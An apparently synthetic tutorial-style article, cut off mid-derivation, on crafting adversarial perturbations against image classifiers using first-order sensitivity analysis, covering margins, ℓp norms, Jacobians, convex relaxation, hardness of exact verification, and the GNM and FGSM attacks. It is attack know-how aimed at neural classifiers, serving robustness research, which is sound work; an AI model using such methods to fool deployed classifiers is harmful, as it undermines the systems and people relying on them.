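# Designing adversarial perturbations by first-order sensitivity analysis

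## Classifiers, small input changes and sensitivity analysis

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to make a machine-learning model err. For example, a change to a photograph can be too faint for a person to notice but still cause an image classifier to assign the wrong label. First-order sensitivity analysis is one way to design such perturbations. It approximates the model's output near a given input with a linear function, so a formula can often replace a long numerical search. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) built a general method on this idea at RWTH Aachen University in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, and extended it later that year in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*.

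### Scores, labels and margins

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one label from a fixed set. It computes a score f_l(x) for every class l and predicts the label k with the highest score. Balda and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities that add up to one. Many networks compute raw scores first and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each raw score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This does not change the ranking of the classes.

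Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a training loss C. This is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adds a perturbation η to the input x, so the model's input becomes x + η.

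The label gives the attacker nothing to follow while making that adjustment. If one pixel changes slightly, the label almost always stays as it was, and at the boundary between two classes it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The scores vary gradually, and Balda Cañizares (2019), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks in the Presence of Adversarial Perturbations*, notes that for many classifiers one can take them to be differentiable almost everywhere. The attacker can thus work with the gap between the predicted class and each rival,

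m_l(η) = f_k(x + η) − f_l(x + η),

and with the smallest of these gaps over all l other than k, the margin m(η). With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the margin is 0.2. The prediction changes when the margin falls below zero.

The attacker needs gradients to find which way the margin slopes, and computing them requires white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Computing gradients uses only part of that knowledge, the architecture and the trained weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, but the main reason NIST gives for studying such attacks is that they test a system against the worst case.

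### The size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a measure, and the usual choice is an ℓp norm:

‖η‖_p = (|η₁|^p + … + |η_n|^p)^(1/p).

For η = (3, −4, 0), the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, 7, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, 5. As p grows without limit, the ℓp norm approaches the largest absolute value, so the ℓ∞ norm is 4.

The choice of norm matters more for images than for three numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. If the attacker shifts only one pixel by 0.1, all three norms are 0.1. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to that limit, while a limit on the ℓ1 norm restricts the total change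 across all pixels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify the ℓ∞ norm by the limited precision of stored images. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer to two inputs that differ by less than this in every pixel. The argument is sound but covers only very small changes. In their MNIST experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed shifts of 0.25, which they defended on the grounds that the digits are nearly pure black and white and that people read the altered ones without difficulty.

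### The first searches and their cost

NIST traces adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters to 2004. Work on adversarial examples for deep networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. Given an image and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network assign the label l while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

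A condition on the label is awkward for a numerical method, for the reason already given. Szegedy and colleagues put the loss in its place and minimised

c‖η‖ + C(x + η, l),

where C(x + η, l) is the loss that the network would incur if l were the correct class, and the constant c sets the price of a larger perturbation. They ran L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients, and wrapped a line search around it to find a suitable c. One adversarial example thus took a series of optimisation runs, each with its own sequence of gradient computations.

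Even then the answer was approximate, because the loss of a neural network is not convex. A convex function of two variables is shaped like a bowl, and a marble released anywhere on its side rolls to the lowest point. A non-convex function can have two valleys, and the marble may come to rest in the shallower one. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid ellipsoid is convex, but a crescent is not, because the line between its tips leaves the shape. A convex problem is one of minimizing a convex function over a convex region, and eCampusOntario's *Convex Optimization Problems* states that every local minimum of such a problem is a global one. Szegedy and colleagues point out that their penalty method would have found the exact closest image if the loss had been convex.

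The search still produced an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, an average root-mean-square distortion of about 0.06 per pixel was enough to reduce two small sigmoid networks to zero accuracy on their training images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused an error rate of at most 5% on the same networks. Since the noise was larger but caused fewer errors, the difference must come from the direction of the perturbation.

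The computation needed to find adversarial examples limited how researchers could use them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the original constrained problem as potentially very difficult to solve, which is why Szegedy's group used a penalty instead. The group had found that training on adversarial examples could improve a network, but Goodfellow and colleagues considered this impractical as long as each training step required its own slow optimisation. A method that found a good direction in one or a few steps would remove this obstacle.

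### Predicting an output error from an input error

Signal processing already used sensitivity analysis, or perturbation analysis, for a closely related problem. The method calculates the output error caused by a known input error, such as when a sensor reads slightly too high or a circuit rounds its numbers. *Sensitivity Analysis for Neural Networks*, a book on these methods, is concerned with disturbances caused by machine imprecision.

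The calculation rests on the first-order Taylor expansion. For a function of one variable it replaces the curve by its tangent. The function t² has the value 9 and the slope 6 at t = 3, so the expansion predicts 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6 at t = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. For a network with many inputs and outputs, the slope becomes the Jacobian J, a matrix whose entry in row l and column j is the derivative of output l with respect to input j:

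f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + J η.

For smooth functions, the leftover error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the perturbation's length, so an analyst can neglect it when η is small, although this rate alone does not determine how small η has to be. Balda and colleagues also note that if J η = 0, the linear formula predicts no change, and any effect of the perturbation comes from the higher-order terms that the formula leaves out.

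*Sensitivity analysis for input vector in multilayer feedforward neural networks* (Fu and Chen, 1993) derived this matrix for layered networks twenty years before the work on adversarial examples. It used the matrix to measure sensitivity to small input disturbances and examined how the weights, the sigmoid functions and the number of layers and nodes affect that sensitivity. The aim was to design networks that generalise well and correct errors. An attacker can use the same matrix to choose an input disturbance that causes errors.

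The matrix has a simple form because a network is a chain of simple steps. Layer i takes the output a_{i−1} of the layer before it, multiplies it by a weight matrix W_i, adds a constant vector b_i and applies an activation function φ_i to each entry:

a_i = φ_i(W_i a_{i−1} + b_i), with a₀ = x.

Let a small error Δ_{i−1} enter this layer. The multiplication turns it into W_i Δ_{i−1}, with no approximation, and the constant b_i does not affect it. The activation function then stretches or shrinks each entry by roughly its own slope at that point. Put those slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D_i that is zero elsewhere, and the error leaving the layer is

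Δ_i ≈ D_i W_i Δ_{i−1}.

Applying the rule from the first layer to the last, layer L, gives the Jacobian of the whole network:

J = D_L W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁.

In *Computing Neural Network Gradients*, Clark derives the same building blocks from the chain rule: the Jacobian of a matrix multiplication is the matrix itself, the Jacobian of an entry-by-entry function is a diagonal matrix of slopes, and the Jacobian of a composition of functions is the product of their Jacobians. The common activation function ReLU, max(0, z), has a slope of 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. It has no single slope at z = 0, so Balda and colleagues use a sub-derivative there, which can be any value between 0 and 1.

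### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The output layer applies no activation function, so D₂ is the identity matrix and drops out. With a semicolon between the rows, the weights are

W₁ = [2, −1; −1, 2], b₁ = (0, −1), W₂ = [2, 1; 1, 2], b₂ = (0, 0).

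At the input x = (1, 1) the hidden units receive 1 and 0. They output 0.731 and 0.5, and their slopes are 0.197 and 0.25. The scores are f₁ = 1.962 and f₂ = 1.731, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.231. Multiplying the matrices gives

D₁W₁ = [0.393, −0.197; −0.25, 0.5],

J = W₂D₁W₁ = [0.536, 0.107; −0.107, 0.803].

The first row of J minus the second is the gradient of the margin, (0.643, −0.697). The margin therefore falls if the first input decreases and the second increases. Two perturbations of this kind, compared with a full recalculation of the network, give these results:

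| Perturbation η | Predicted change in (f₁, f₂) | Actual change | Predicted margin | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.043, 0.091) | (−0.051, 0.086) | 0.097 | 0.094 |
| (−0.2, 0.2) | (−0.086, 0.182) | (−0.119, 0.159) | −0.037 | −0.047 |

The linear approximation correctly predicts that the smaller perturbation leaves the label at class 1 and the larger one switches it to class 2. It predicts the individual scores less accurately. When the perturbation doubles, the error for f₁ grows about fourfold, from 0.008 to 0.033, as expected from a remainder that grows with the square of the perturbation's size. In the first row, the predicted margin is more accurate than either predicted score because both scores happen to fall short of their predictions, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the error.

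The Jacobian describes the network at only one input. Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit, valid for all inputs, on how much each layer can magnify an error. For AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of weights, the limits range from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and their product is roughly 790,000, ignoring the normalisation steps. A small product would have guaranteed that no small perturbation could do harm, but a large one proves little because it assumes that an error meets the worst case in every layer. An attacker also cannot use the product to choose the direction of a perturbation, as they can with the gradient at a particular input.

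That gradient also takes little computation. Training already uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how the loss depends on the weights. In Clark's worked example, one further multiplication by the first weight matrix gives the gradient with respect to the input. The calculation starts from the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the raw scores, which is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In the small network above, if class 1 is correct, this derivative is (−0.442, 0.442), and multiplying it by J gives an input gradient of (−0.285, 0.308). The loss rises as the first input decreases and the second increases, which is the same direction in which the margin falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step based on such a loss gradient, while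 DeepFool, a later attack, linearises the scores and looks for the nearest class boundary.

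## How the attacker's problem becomes convex

If an attacker alters a picture of a 3 until it shows an 8, and the classifier answers "8", the classifier has made no error. An adversarial perturbation therefore has to meet two conditions: the classifier's label changes, and the label that a person would give stays the same. Balda and colleagues express the condition on human sight through an oracle classifier, an imaginary classifier that always agrees with the naked eye. Let h_l be the oracle's score for class l. The attacker starts from an input x to which both classifiers assign class k, and looks for a perturbation η with

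f_k(x + η) − max f_l(x + η) < 0,

h_k(x + η) − max h_l(x + η) > 0,

where each maximum runs over all classes l other than k. The left side of the upper line is the classifier's margin m(η), and the left side of the lower line is the oracle's margin.

Balda and colleagues begin with both conditions because the attacks they build on each guarantee only one. FGSM keeps the perturbation within a fixed size but may leave the label unchanged, while DeepFool changes the label but may need a perturbation that people can see. Nobody can solve the combined problem numerically as it stands. The oracle's scores are unknown, since a person can name the digit in an image but cannot supply a formula with gradients, and the classifier's margin, though known, is not convex.

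### The cost of an exact answer

Even if the attacker knew exactly which inputs the oracle accepts, the margin alone would make the problem hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. An ℓ∞ attack is a case of this question. The limit on the change in each pixel is a linear constraint on the input, and the requirement that a rival class score at least as high as class k is a linear constraint on the output.

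Katz and colleagues state that the question is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to such a problem quickly, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method finds a solution quickly in every case, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them.

Their proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

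y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the inner sum is 0 and so is y. For every other choice of truth values, the sum is at least 1 and y is 1. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the chosen values satisfy the whole formula.

Inputs to a network can also be fractions. With a = b = 0.5 and c = 1, the unit above outputs 1 even though neither a nor b has a truth value. Katz and colleagues added units to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this construction still had similar problems, and that the other half of the proof did not show that a solution exists with few enough digits to check quickly. They saw no reason to doubt the claim itself, and they repaired both halves. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard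 for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows the connection with adversarial perturbations directly, using a network whose input has one entry for each variable of a 3-SAT formula. If every entry is 0 or 1, the output is the number of clauses that assignment satisfies. For any other input, the output is no higher than the number satisfied after rounding every entry to 0 or 1. At the all-grey input, where every entry is 0.5, the output is 0.

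Suppose a classifier uses this network's output as the score for class 2, and gives class 1 a constant score half a point below the number of clauses. The classifier assigns the all-grey input to class 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can move every entry to any value between 0 and 1, and can switch the label to class 2 if and only if the formula has a solution. A method that always decided quickly whether an adversarial perturbation exists would therefore also decide 3-SAT quickly. A budget of 0.5 is large for an image, but with larger weights in the first layer, the same argument holds for arbitrarily small budgets.

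The repaired proof also shows that the difficulty lies in finding the right combination of ReLU states. Each ReLU unit is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, with an output of 0. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function and the remaining question is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. But a network with 300 ReLU units, the size of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues examined, has 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90. Their solver could still prove properties of these networks because it could ignore many of the units during the search.

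NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the 3-SAT constructions use weights chosen with great precision. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, adding random noise to every weight and bias does not remove the difficulty. Even with the noise, no method that always answers correctly has an expected running time that stays polynomial for every network.

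Attacking a network is easier than proving it safe, because an attack needs only one perturbation within the budget that works, while a proof must rule out all of them. An attack can also succeed without finding the closest adversarial example, as the search by Szegedy and colleagues showed. The attacker can therefore replace the exact problem with an approximate one, as long as the solutions often work on the real network.

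### A norm budget in place of the oracle

Balda and colleagues first replace the oracle's condition with a limit on the size of the perturbation, ‖η‖_p ≤ ε. Balda Cañizares justifies this most fully, by applying sensitivity analysis to the oracle itself. People's judgement of an image is robust, so a small perturbation should shift the oracle's scores at most in proportion to its norm. If the oracle's margin starts at M > 0 and falls by at most c‖η‖_p, no perturbation with a norm below M/c changes the oracle's label, so the attacker can satisfy the oracle's condition by choosing ε below M/c.

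The argument shows that a suitable ε exists, but nobody can calculate it because M and c, like the oracle, are unknown. In practice researchers pick ε by judgement, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for MNIST. The budget also excludes many changes that people would accept. For example, brightening a whole photograph by 0.3 produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.3, but viewers still recognise what the photograph shows.

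The opposite error occurs when the budget is too large. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trained classifiers with a penalty that keeps the gradients of different class scores close together. For some images, the change needed to alter the classifier's label was so large that the altered image actually showed the other class. An attack that counted such a change as a success would violate the oracle's condition.

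With this replacement, the attacker looks for η with

m(η) < 0 and ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

For the ℓ∞ norm, *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines this problem as robustness verification. The problem no longer involves the unknown oracle, but it remains NP-hard because it still contains the true margin.

### A linear function in place of the margin

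The other replacement is the first-order Taylor expansion. Let g be the gradient of the margin at η = 0, and let g·η be the sum of the products g_iη_i over all inputs. The attacker replaces m(η) with m(0) + g·η and looks for η with

m(0) + g·η < 0 and ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

Balda and colleagues credit Hein and Andriushchenko with an earlier derivation of the same problem.

For a ReLU network, linearisation removes the search over active and inactive units. The Jacobian uses each unit's slope at x, so the linearised problem fixes every unit in its current state and considers only one of the 2^n combinations that n units allow. If the scores are the network's raw outputs, the linear formula is exact until a perturbation switches some unit. Katz and colleagues describe earlier verification work that made the same simplification by examining only small regions in which no unit changes state. They note that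 this makes the problem convex but covers only an approximation of the desired property.

To prove that the new problem is convex, take two perturbations η and η′ that satisfy both conditions, and a number t between 0 and 1. The point tη + (1 − t)η′ lies on the straight line between them. Its linearised margin is

m(0) + g·(tη + (1 − t)η′) = t(m(0) + g·η) + (1 − t)(m(0) + g·η′).

Both brackets on the right are negative, so the sum is negative. For the size, the triangle inequality gives

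‖tη + (1 − t)η′‖_p ≤ t‖η‖_p + (1 − t)‖η′‖_p ≤ tε + (1 − t)ε = ε.

The linearised margin is negative on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The perturbations within the budget form a norm ball, which in two dimensions is a square for ℓ∞, a disc for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1. The solutions are the points in both regions. Both regions are convex, and the overlap of convex regions is always convex, so every point between two solutions is also a solution.

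The proof requires p to be at least 1, because the triangle inequality fails for smaller values. The proof also fails if the attacker limits the number of pixels that change. The perturbations (1, 0) and (0, 1) each change one pixel, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), changes two. Attackers commonly limit the ℓ1 norm instead, since its ball is convex and solutions under it tend to have few non-zero entries.

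Balda and colleagues regard it as a main advantage of the formulation that an attacker can add other convex constraints. The most common one keeps the altered image valid. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, each entry of η has to satisfy

−x_i ≤ η_i ≤ 1 − x_i.

Each pixel adds two half-spaces, so a 784-pixel MNIST image adds 1,568, and the intersection is still convex. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 matters on MNIST because most pixels are close to black or white. With ε = 0.25, a pixel at 0 can only become brighter and a pixel at 1 can only become darker, each by up to 0.25.

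Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel has its own interval, so the attacker can ignore the limits on pixel values at first and then clip the result to the valid range. This lowers the linearised margin as much as including the limits from the start would. Under the ℓ2 norm, clipping leaves part of the perturbation budget unused, because stopping one pixel at its limit leaves room for larger changes to others. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms that include the pixel limits and take a number of steps proportional to d log d for d inputs, about as many as sorting d numbers takes.

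### When the budget is too small

A convex problem may have no solution at all. The half-space where the linearised margin is negative can lie entirely outside the norm ball. Balda and colleagues give a test for this case: the linearised problem is infeasible if

ε‖g‖_q < m(0), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of the ℓp norm, meaning the largest value of g·a over all vectors a with ‖a‖_p ≤ 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. In the ℓ∞ case, each entry of η can move by at most ε in either direction, so it can lower the linearised margin by at most ε|g_i|. The total reduction is at most the sum of these terms, which is ε‖g‖₁.

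The general proof takes one line. By the definition of the dual norm, g·η is at least −ε‖g‖_q whenever ‖η‖_p ≤ ε, and therefore

m(0) + g·η ≥ m(0) − ε‖g‖_q > 0.

The smallest linearised margin that a perturbation within the budget can reach is m(0) − ε‖g‖_q. The problem therefore has a solution, meaning a perturbation that makes this margin negative, exactly when ε‖g‖_q is greater than m(0). If the two are equal, the linearised margin can reach zero but cannot fall below it. Pixel limits only remove perturbations, so an infeasible problem remains infeasible, but a feasible one may lose all its solutions.

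Rearranging the test gives a critical budget,

r = m(0) / ‖g‖_q.

The linearised problem has solutions only for budgets above r. Balda and colleagues go further and conclude that an adversarial perturbation must have an ℓp norm of at least r. They take a small ratio r to mean that a classifier is easy to fool at x, and propose the average of r over a test set as a measure of robustness. This average takes little computation because it needs only the margin and its gradient for each image. The measure introduced with DeepFool, the average relative size of the smallest successful perturbation, requires an attack on every image.

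The proof gives a minimum perturbation for the linearised margin only, and the true margin can reach zero at a smaller one. The two-input sigmoid network from the earlier worked example has a margin of 0.231 and a margin gradient of (0.643, −0.697) at x = (1, 1), so the linearised minimum in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.231/1.340, or about 0.172. The network changes its label when the second hidden unit overtakes the first, which happens at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 1/6, or about 0.167. A perturbation of size 0.17 can therefore change the label, although it is smaller than the linearised minimum.

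The discrepancy here is only about 3%, but it can be much larger if the scores are probabilities, as Balda and colleagues assume. If a classifier has two classes with linear raw scores and assigns a probability of 0.99 to the predicted class, the gap z between the raw scores is the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6. Because z is linear, dividing it by the dual norm of its gradient gives the exact distance to the boundary. The gap between the probabilities is 0.98, but softmax is so flat at this point that the gradient of this gap is only 0.0198 times the gradient of z. The ratio computed from the probabilities is therefore 49.5 divided by the same norm, nearly eleven times the true distance.

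### Two ways to guarantee a solution

An attacker usually wants a perturbation even if the linearised problem is infeasible. Balda Cañizares mentions the option of starting with a small ε and solving the problem repeatedly. The main proposal is to keep one of the two conditions and turn the other into a quantity to minimise. If the attacker keeps the norm budget, the problem becomes

minimise m(0) + g·η subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

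Balda and colleagues call this the gradient-based norm-constrained method (GNM). Its optimisation problem always has a solution because the norm ball is never empty, but the linearised margin may stay above zero and the label may not change.

If the attacker insists on the change of label, the problem becomes

minimise ‖η‖_p subject to m(0) + g·η ≤ 0.

This problem also has a solution unless the gradient is zero, but the perturbation may be large enough for people to notice. The constraint allows a margin of exactly zero because, under a strict inequality, any allowed perturbation could be made slightly smaller, so there would be no smallest one.

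Both problems are convex and have closed-form solutions. The smallest norm in the second problem is the critical budget r, so GNM brings the linearised margin below zero exactly when ε exceeds r. The choice between the problems depends on which failure the attacker can tolerate. Someone comparing classifiers at a fixed perturbation size would choose GNM, and someone measuring how far an image lies from the nearest error would minimise the norm.

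### More than two classes

The label changes as soon as the gap m_l(η) to any rival class l falls below zero. If the attacker linearises every gap separately, each rival class has its own half-space,

m_l(0) + g_l·η < 0.

The perturbations that cause an error form the union of these half-spaces, and a union of convex regions need not be convex.

A classifier with two inputs and three classes is enough to show this. Suppose its scores are affine, meaning that each is a linear function plus a constant, so that linearisation introduces no error. It predicts class 1 at x, and the gaps to the other classes are

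m_2(η) = 1 + 0.6η₁ + 0.8η₂,

m_3(η) = 2 + 4η₁ − 3η₂.

The gradients are g_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and g_3 = (4, −3). The following perturbations lie on a straight line, with the middle row exactly halfway between the other two:

| Perturbation η | m_2(η) | m_3(η) | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| (−0.65, −0.35) | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1 |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | 1.06 | −0.1 | 3 |

Both ends of the line cause an error but the midpoint does not, so the set of successful perturbations is not convex. The perturbations that leave the label at class 1 do form a convex region, because each must satisfy a linear condition for every rival class at once. The attacker starts inside this region and must cross one of its flat faces to change the label.

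The attacker can split the problem into one convex problem for each rival class, each with a single half-space, and keep the best result. Under a fixed budget, the best result is the one with the lowest linearised gap; otherwise, it is the smallest perturbation. Splitting the problem misses no successful perturbation, because each one lies in at least one of the half-spaces. The computation grows with the number of classes, since a ten-class digit classifier requires solving nine problems and a 1,000-class classifier requires 999. A targeted attack requires only one, because the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance.

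Linearising the overall margin m(η) instead leaves only one competing class in the problem: the runner-up, which has the second-highest score. The runner-up's gap is the smallest at η = 0 and remains the smallest for very small perturbations, so the gradient of m(η) at zero is the gradient of that gap. If two classes tie for second place, the margin has a kink at zero and no gradient. In their first paper, Balda and colleagues refer to analysing each individual function, but the problem they write down contains only the gradient of the overall margin.

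In the three-class example, the runner-up is class 2, since its gap of 1 is smaller than class 3's gap of 2. Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The ℓ1 norm of g_2 is 1.4, and 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 is less than 1, so by the theorem the linearised problem is infeasible for class 2. The gap for class 3 is twice as large but can close five times as fast, because the ℓ1 norm of its gradient is 7. Since 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 is greater than 2, the linearised problem is feasible for class 3. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.3) in the table stays within the budget and changes the label to class 3.

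The theorem is correct for the problem it describes, which involves only class 2. However, both papers and the thesis by Balda Cañizares wrongly treat the ratio r as the minimum size of any adversarial perturbation. For the runner-up, r is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, while the true ℓ∞ distance to an error is 2/7, or about 0.29. The margin divided by the norm of its gradient is therefore not a lower bound on the true distance, even for an affine classifier, where linearisation is exact for each gap.

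Hein and Andriushchenko give the correct distance for linear classifiers, which uses the smallest ratio over all rival classes:

min over l ≠ k of m_l(0) / ‖g_l‖_q.

For classifiers with curved scores, replacing the norm of the gradient at x with its largest value in a region around x gives a guaranteed lower bound.

The same correction applies to the proposed measure of robustness. For affine scores, the runner-up's ratio is never smaller than the true distance, so averaging it over a test set never understates a classifier's robustness and may overstate it. The error is zero if the runner-up is the nearest class for every image, and it grows with the number of images for which a lower-scoring class is nearer.

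## The strongest perturbation within a fixed size, and FGSM

GNM finds the perturbation η that minimises the linearised margin m(0) + g·η subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε. The largest possible reduction is ε‖g‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, and one formula gives the perturbation that achieves it for every ℓp norm.

### The formula for a general norm

Hölder's inequality states that any two vectors g and η satisfy

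|g·η| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖η‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Its proof also shows when the two sides are equal. For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the proof starts from Young's inequality, which holds for all non-negative numbers a and b:

ab ≤ a^q/q + b^p/p,

with equality only if a^q = b^p. Suppose first that ‖g‖_q = ‖η‖_p = 1. Setting a = |g_i| and b = |η_i| and adding up over all entries gives a total of at most 1/q + 1/p = 1, as Hölder's inequality requires. The total equals 1 only if |η_i|^p = |g_i|^q for every i. Because q/p = q − 1, this means that |η_i| = |g_i|^(q−1).

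To lower the margin, each entry of η must also have the opposite sign to the matching entry of the gradient. Scaling both vectors back to their original sizes gives the solution

η_i = −ε sign(g_i) (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1),

where sign(g_i) is 1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative entry and 0 for a zero. Balda and colleagues give this formula as the closed-form solution of GNM. Multiplying each η_i by g_i and adding up the products gives −ε‖g‖_q, so the perturbation achieves the largest possible reduction.

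The budget ε sets the perturbation's size but not its direction, so an attacker can compute the gradient once and use it to build a perturbation for any budget.

### The formula for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1

With the gradient g = (4, −3) and a budget of 1, the three common norms give these solutions:

| Norm | Perturbation η | Reduction in the linearised margin |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−1, 1) | 7 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 5 |
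| ℓ1 | (−1, 0) | 4 |

For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1 and the exponent q − 1 is 0, so the formula becomes

η = −ε sign(g).

Every input with a non-zero gradient moves by the full ε, even if it barely affects the margin, because moving one input does not reduce how far the others can move.

For the ℓ2 norm, q is 2 and the solution is −εg/‖g‖₂, a step directly against the gradient. Here ε limits the combined change across all inputs, and each input changes in proportion to its gradient entry.

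For the ℓ1 norm, q is infinite and the solution is a limit of the general formula. The whole budget goes to the input whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value. If several inputs tie, the attacker can divide the budget among them in any way.

In a greyscale image, each input is one pixel, so the ℓ1 solution is a single-pixel attack. A colour pixel has three inputs, for red, green and blue, and the ℓ1 solution changes only one of them. Balda and colleagues also solve the problem of changing one whole pixel by at most ε per colour. The attacker adds up the absolute values of the gradient entries for the three colours of each pixel, picks the pixel with the largest sum, and moves each of that pixel's values by ε in the direction that lowers the margin.

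### The effect of a limited pixel range

If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, each pixel under the ℓ∞ norm moves by ε or as far as its range allows, whichever is less:

η_i = −min(ε, x_i) if g_i > 0,

η_i = min(ε, 1 − x_i) if g_i < 0.

For four pixels with values (0, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9), a gradient of (2, 1, 3, −1) and ε = 0.25, the solution without the pixel limits is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25), which lowers the linearised margin by 1.75. With the limits, the solution is (0, −0.25, −0.1, 0.1), which lowers it by only 0.65. The first pixel has a large gradient entry but contributes nothing, because the attacker would need to make it darker and it is already black.

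The limits also change the ℓ1 solution. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 3 cannot use it all on one pixel, since no pixel can change by more than 1. The best strategy is to move the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry as far as its range allows, then do the same for the next largest until the budget runs out.

Attack software usually reaches the ℓ∞ solution by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. Clipping is optional in the CleverHans library, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Without clipping, an attack can appear stronger than it is, because some of its successes may rely on pixel values that no image file can store.

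### From the margin to the training loss

The same solution works for any differentiable quantity that an attacker wants to raise or lower. Goodfellow and colleagues chose the training loss C. They linearised it around x and looked for the perturbation that raises it the most under an ℓ∞ budget:

maximise C + ∇C·η subject to ‖η‖_∞ ≤ ε,

where C and its gradient ∇C are taken at the original input. Since the attacker now wants an increase, the minus sign disappears and the solution is

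η = ε sign(∇C).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which raises the linearised loss by ε‖∇C‖₁. Balda and colleagues recover it from GNM by setting p = ∞ and replacing the margin with the training loss. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) state more generally that the strongest ℓp perturbation raises the linearised loss by ε‖∇C‖_q.

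FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. It uses the correct label to compute the loss, while GNM uses the predicted label. The two labels are the same for any input the model classifies correctly, and k stands for both from here on.

Related attacks replace the sign with another function of the gradient. The Fast Gradient L2 method, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes, divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, as the ℓ2 formula requires. The Fast Gradient Value method uses the raw gradient, so the size of its perturbation depends on how steep the loss is at x. It therefore does not solve the fixed-budget problem for any norm.

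FGSM also moves every pixel by ε even if a smaller change would be enough. An attacker can search for a smaller ε that still changes the label, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that this search only covers perturbations in the direction of the sign vector. A smaller perturbation may exist in another direction.

### When FGSM and GNM agree

To compare the two attacks, take the scores to be the network's raw scores z_l, known as logits. With the softmax probabilities p_l = e^(z_l) / Σ_j e^(z_j), the cross-entropy loss for the correct class k is

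C = −log p_k = −z_k + log Σ_j e^(z_j).

Differentiating with respect to the input gives

∇C = −∇z_k + Σ_j p_j ∇z_j,

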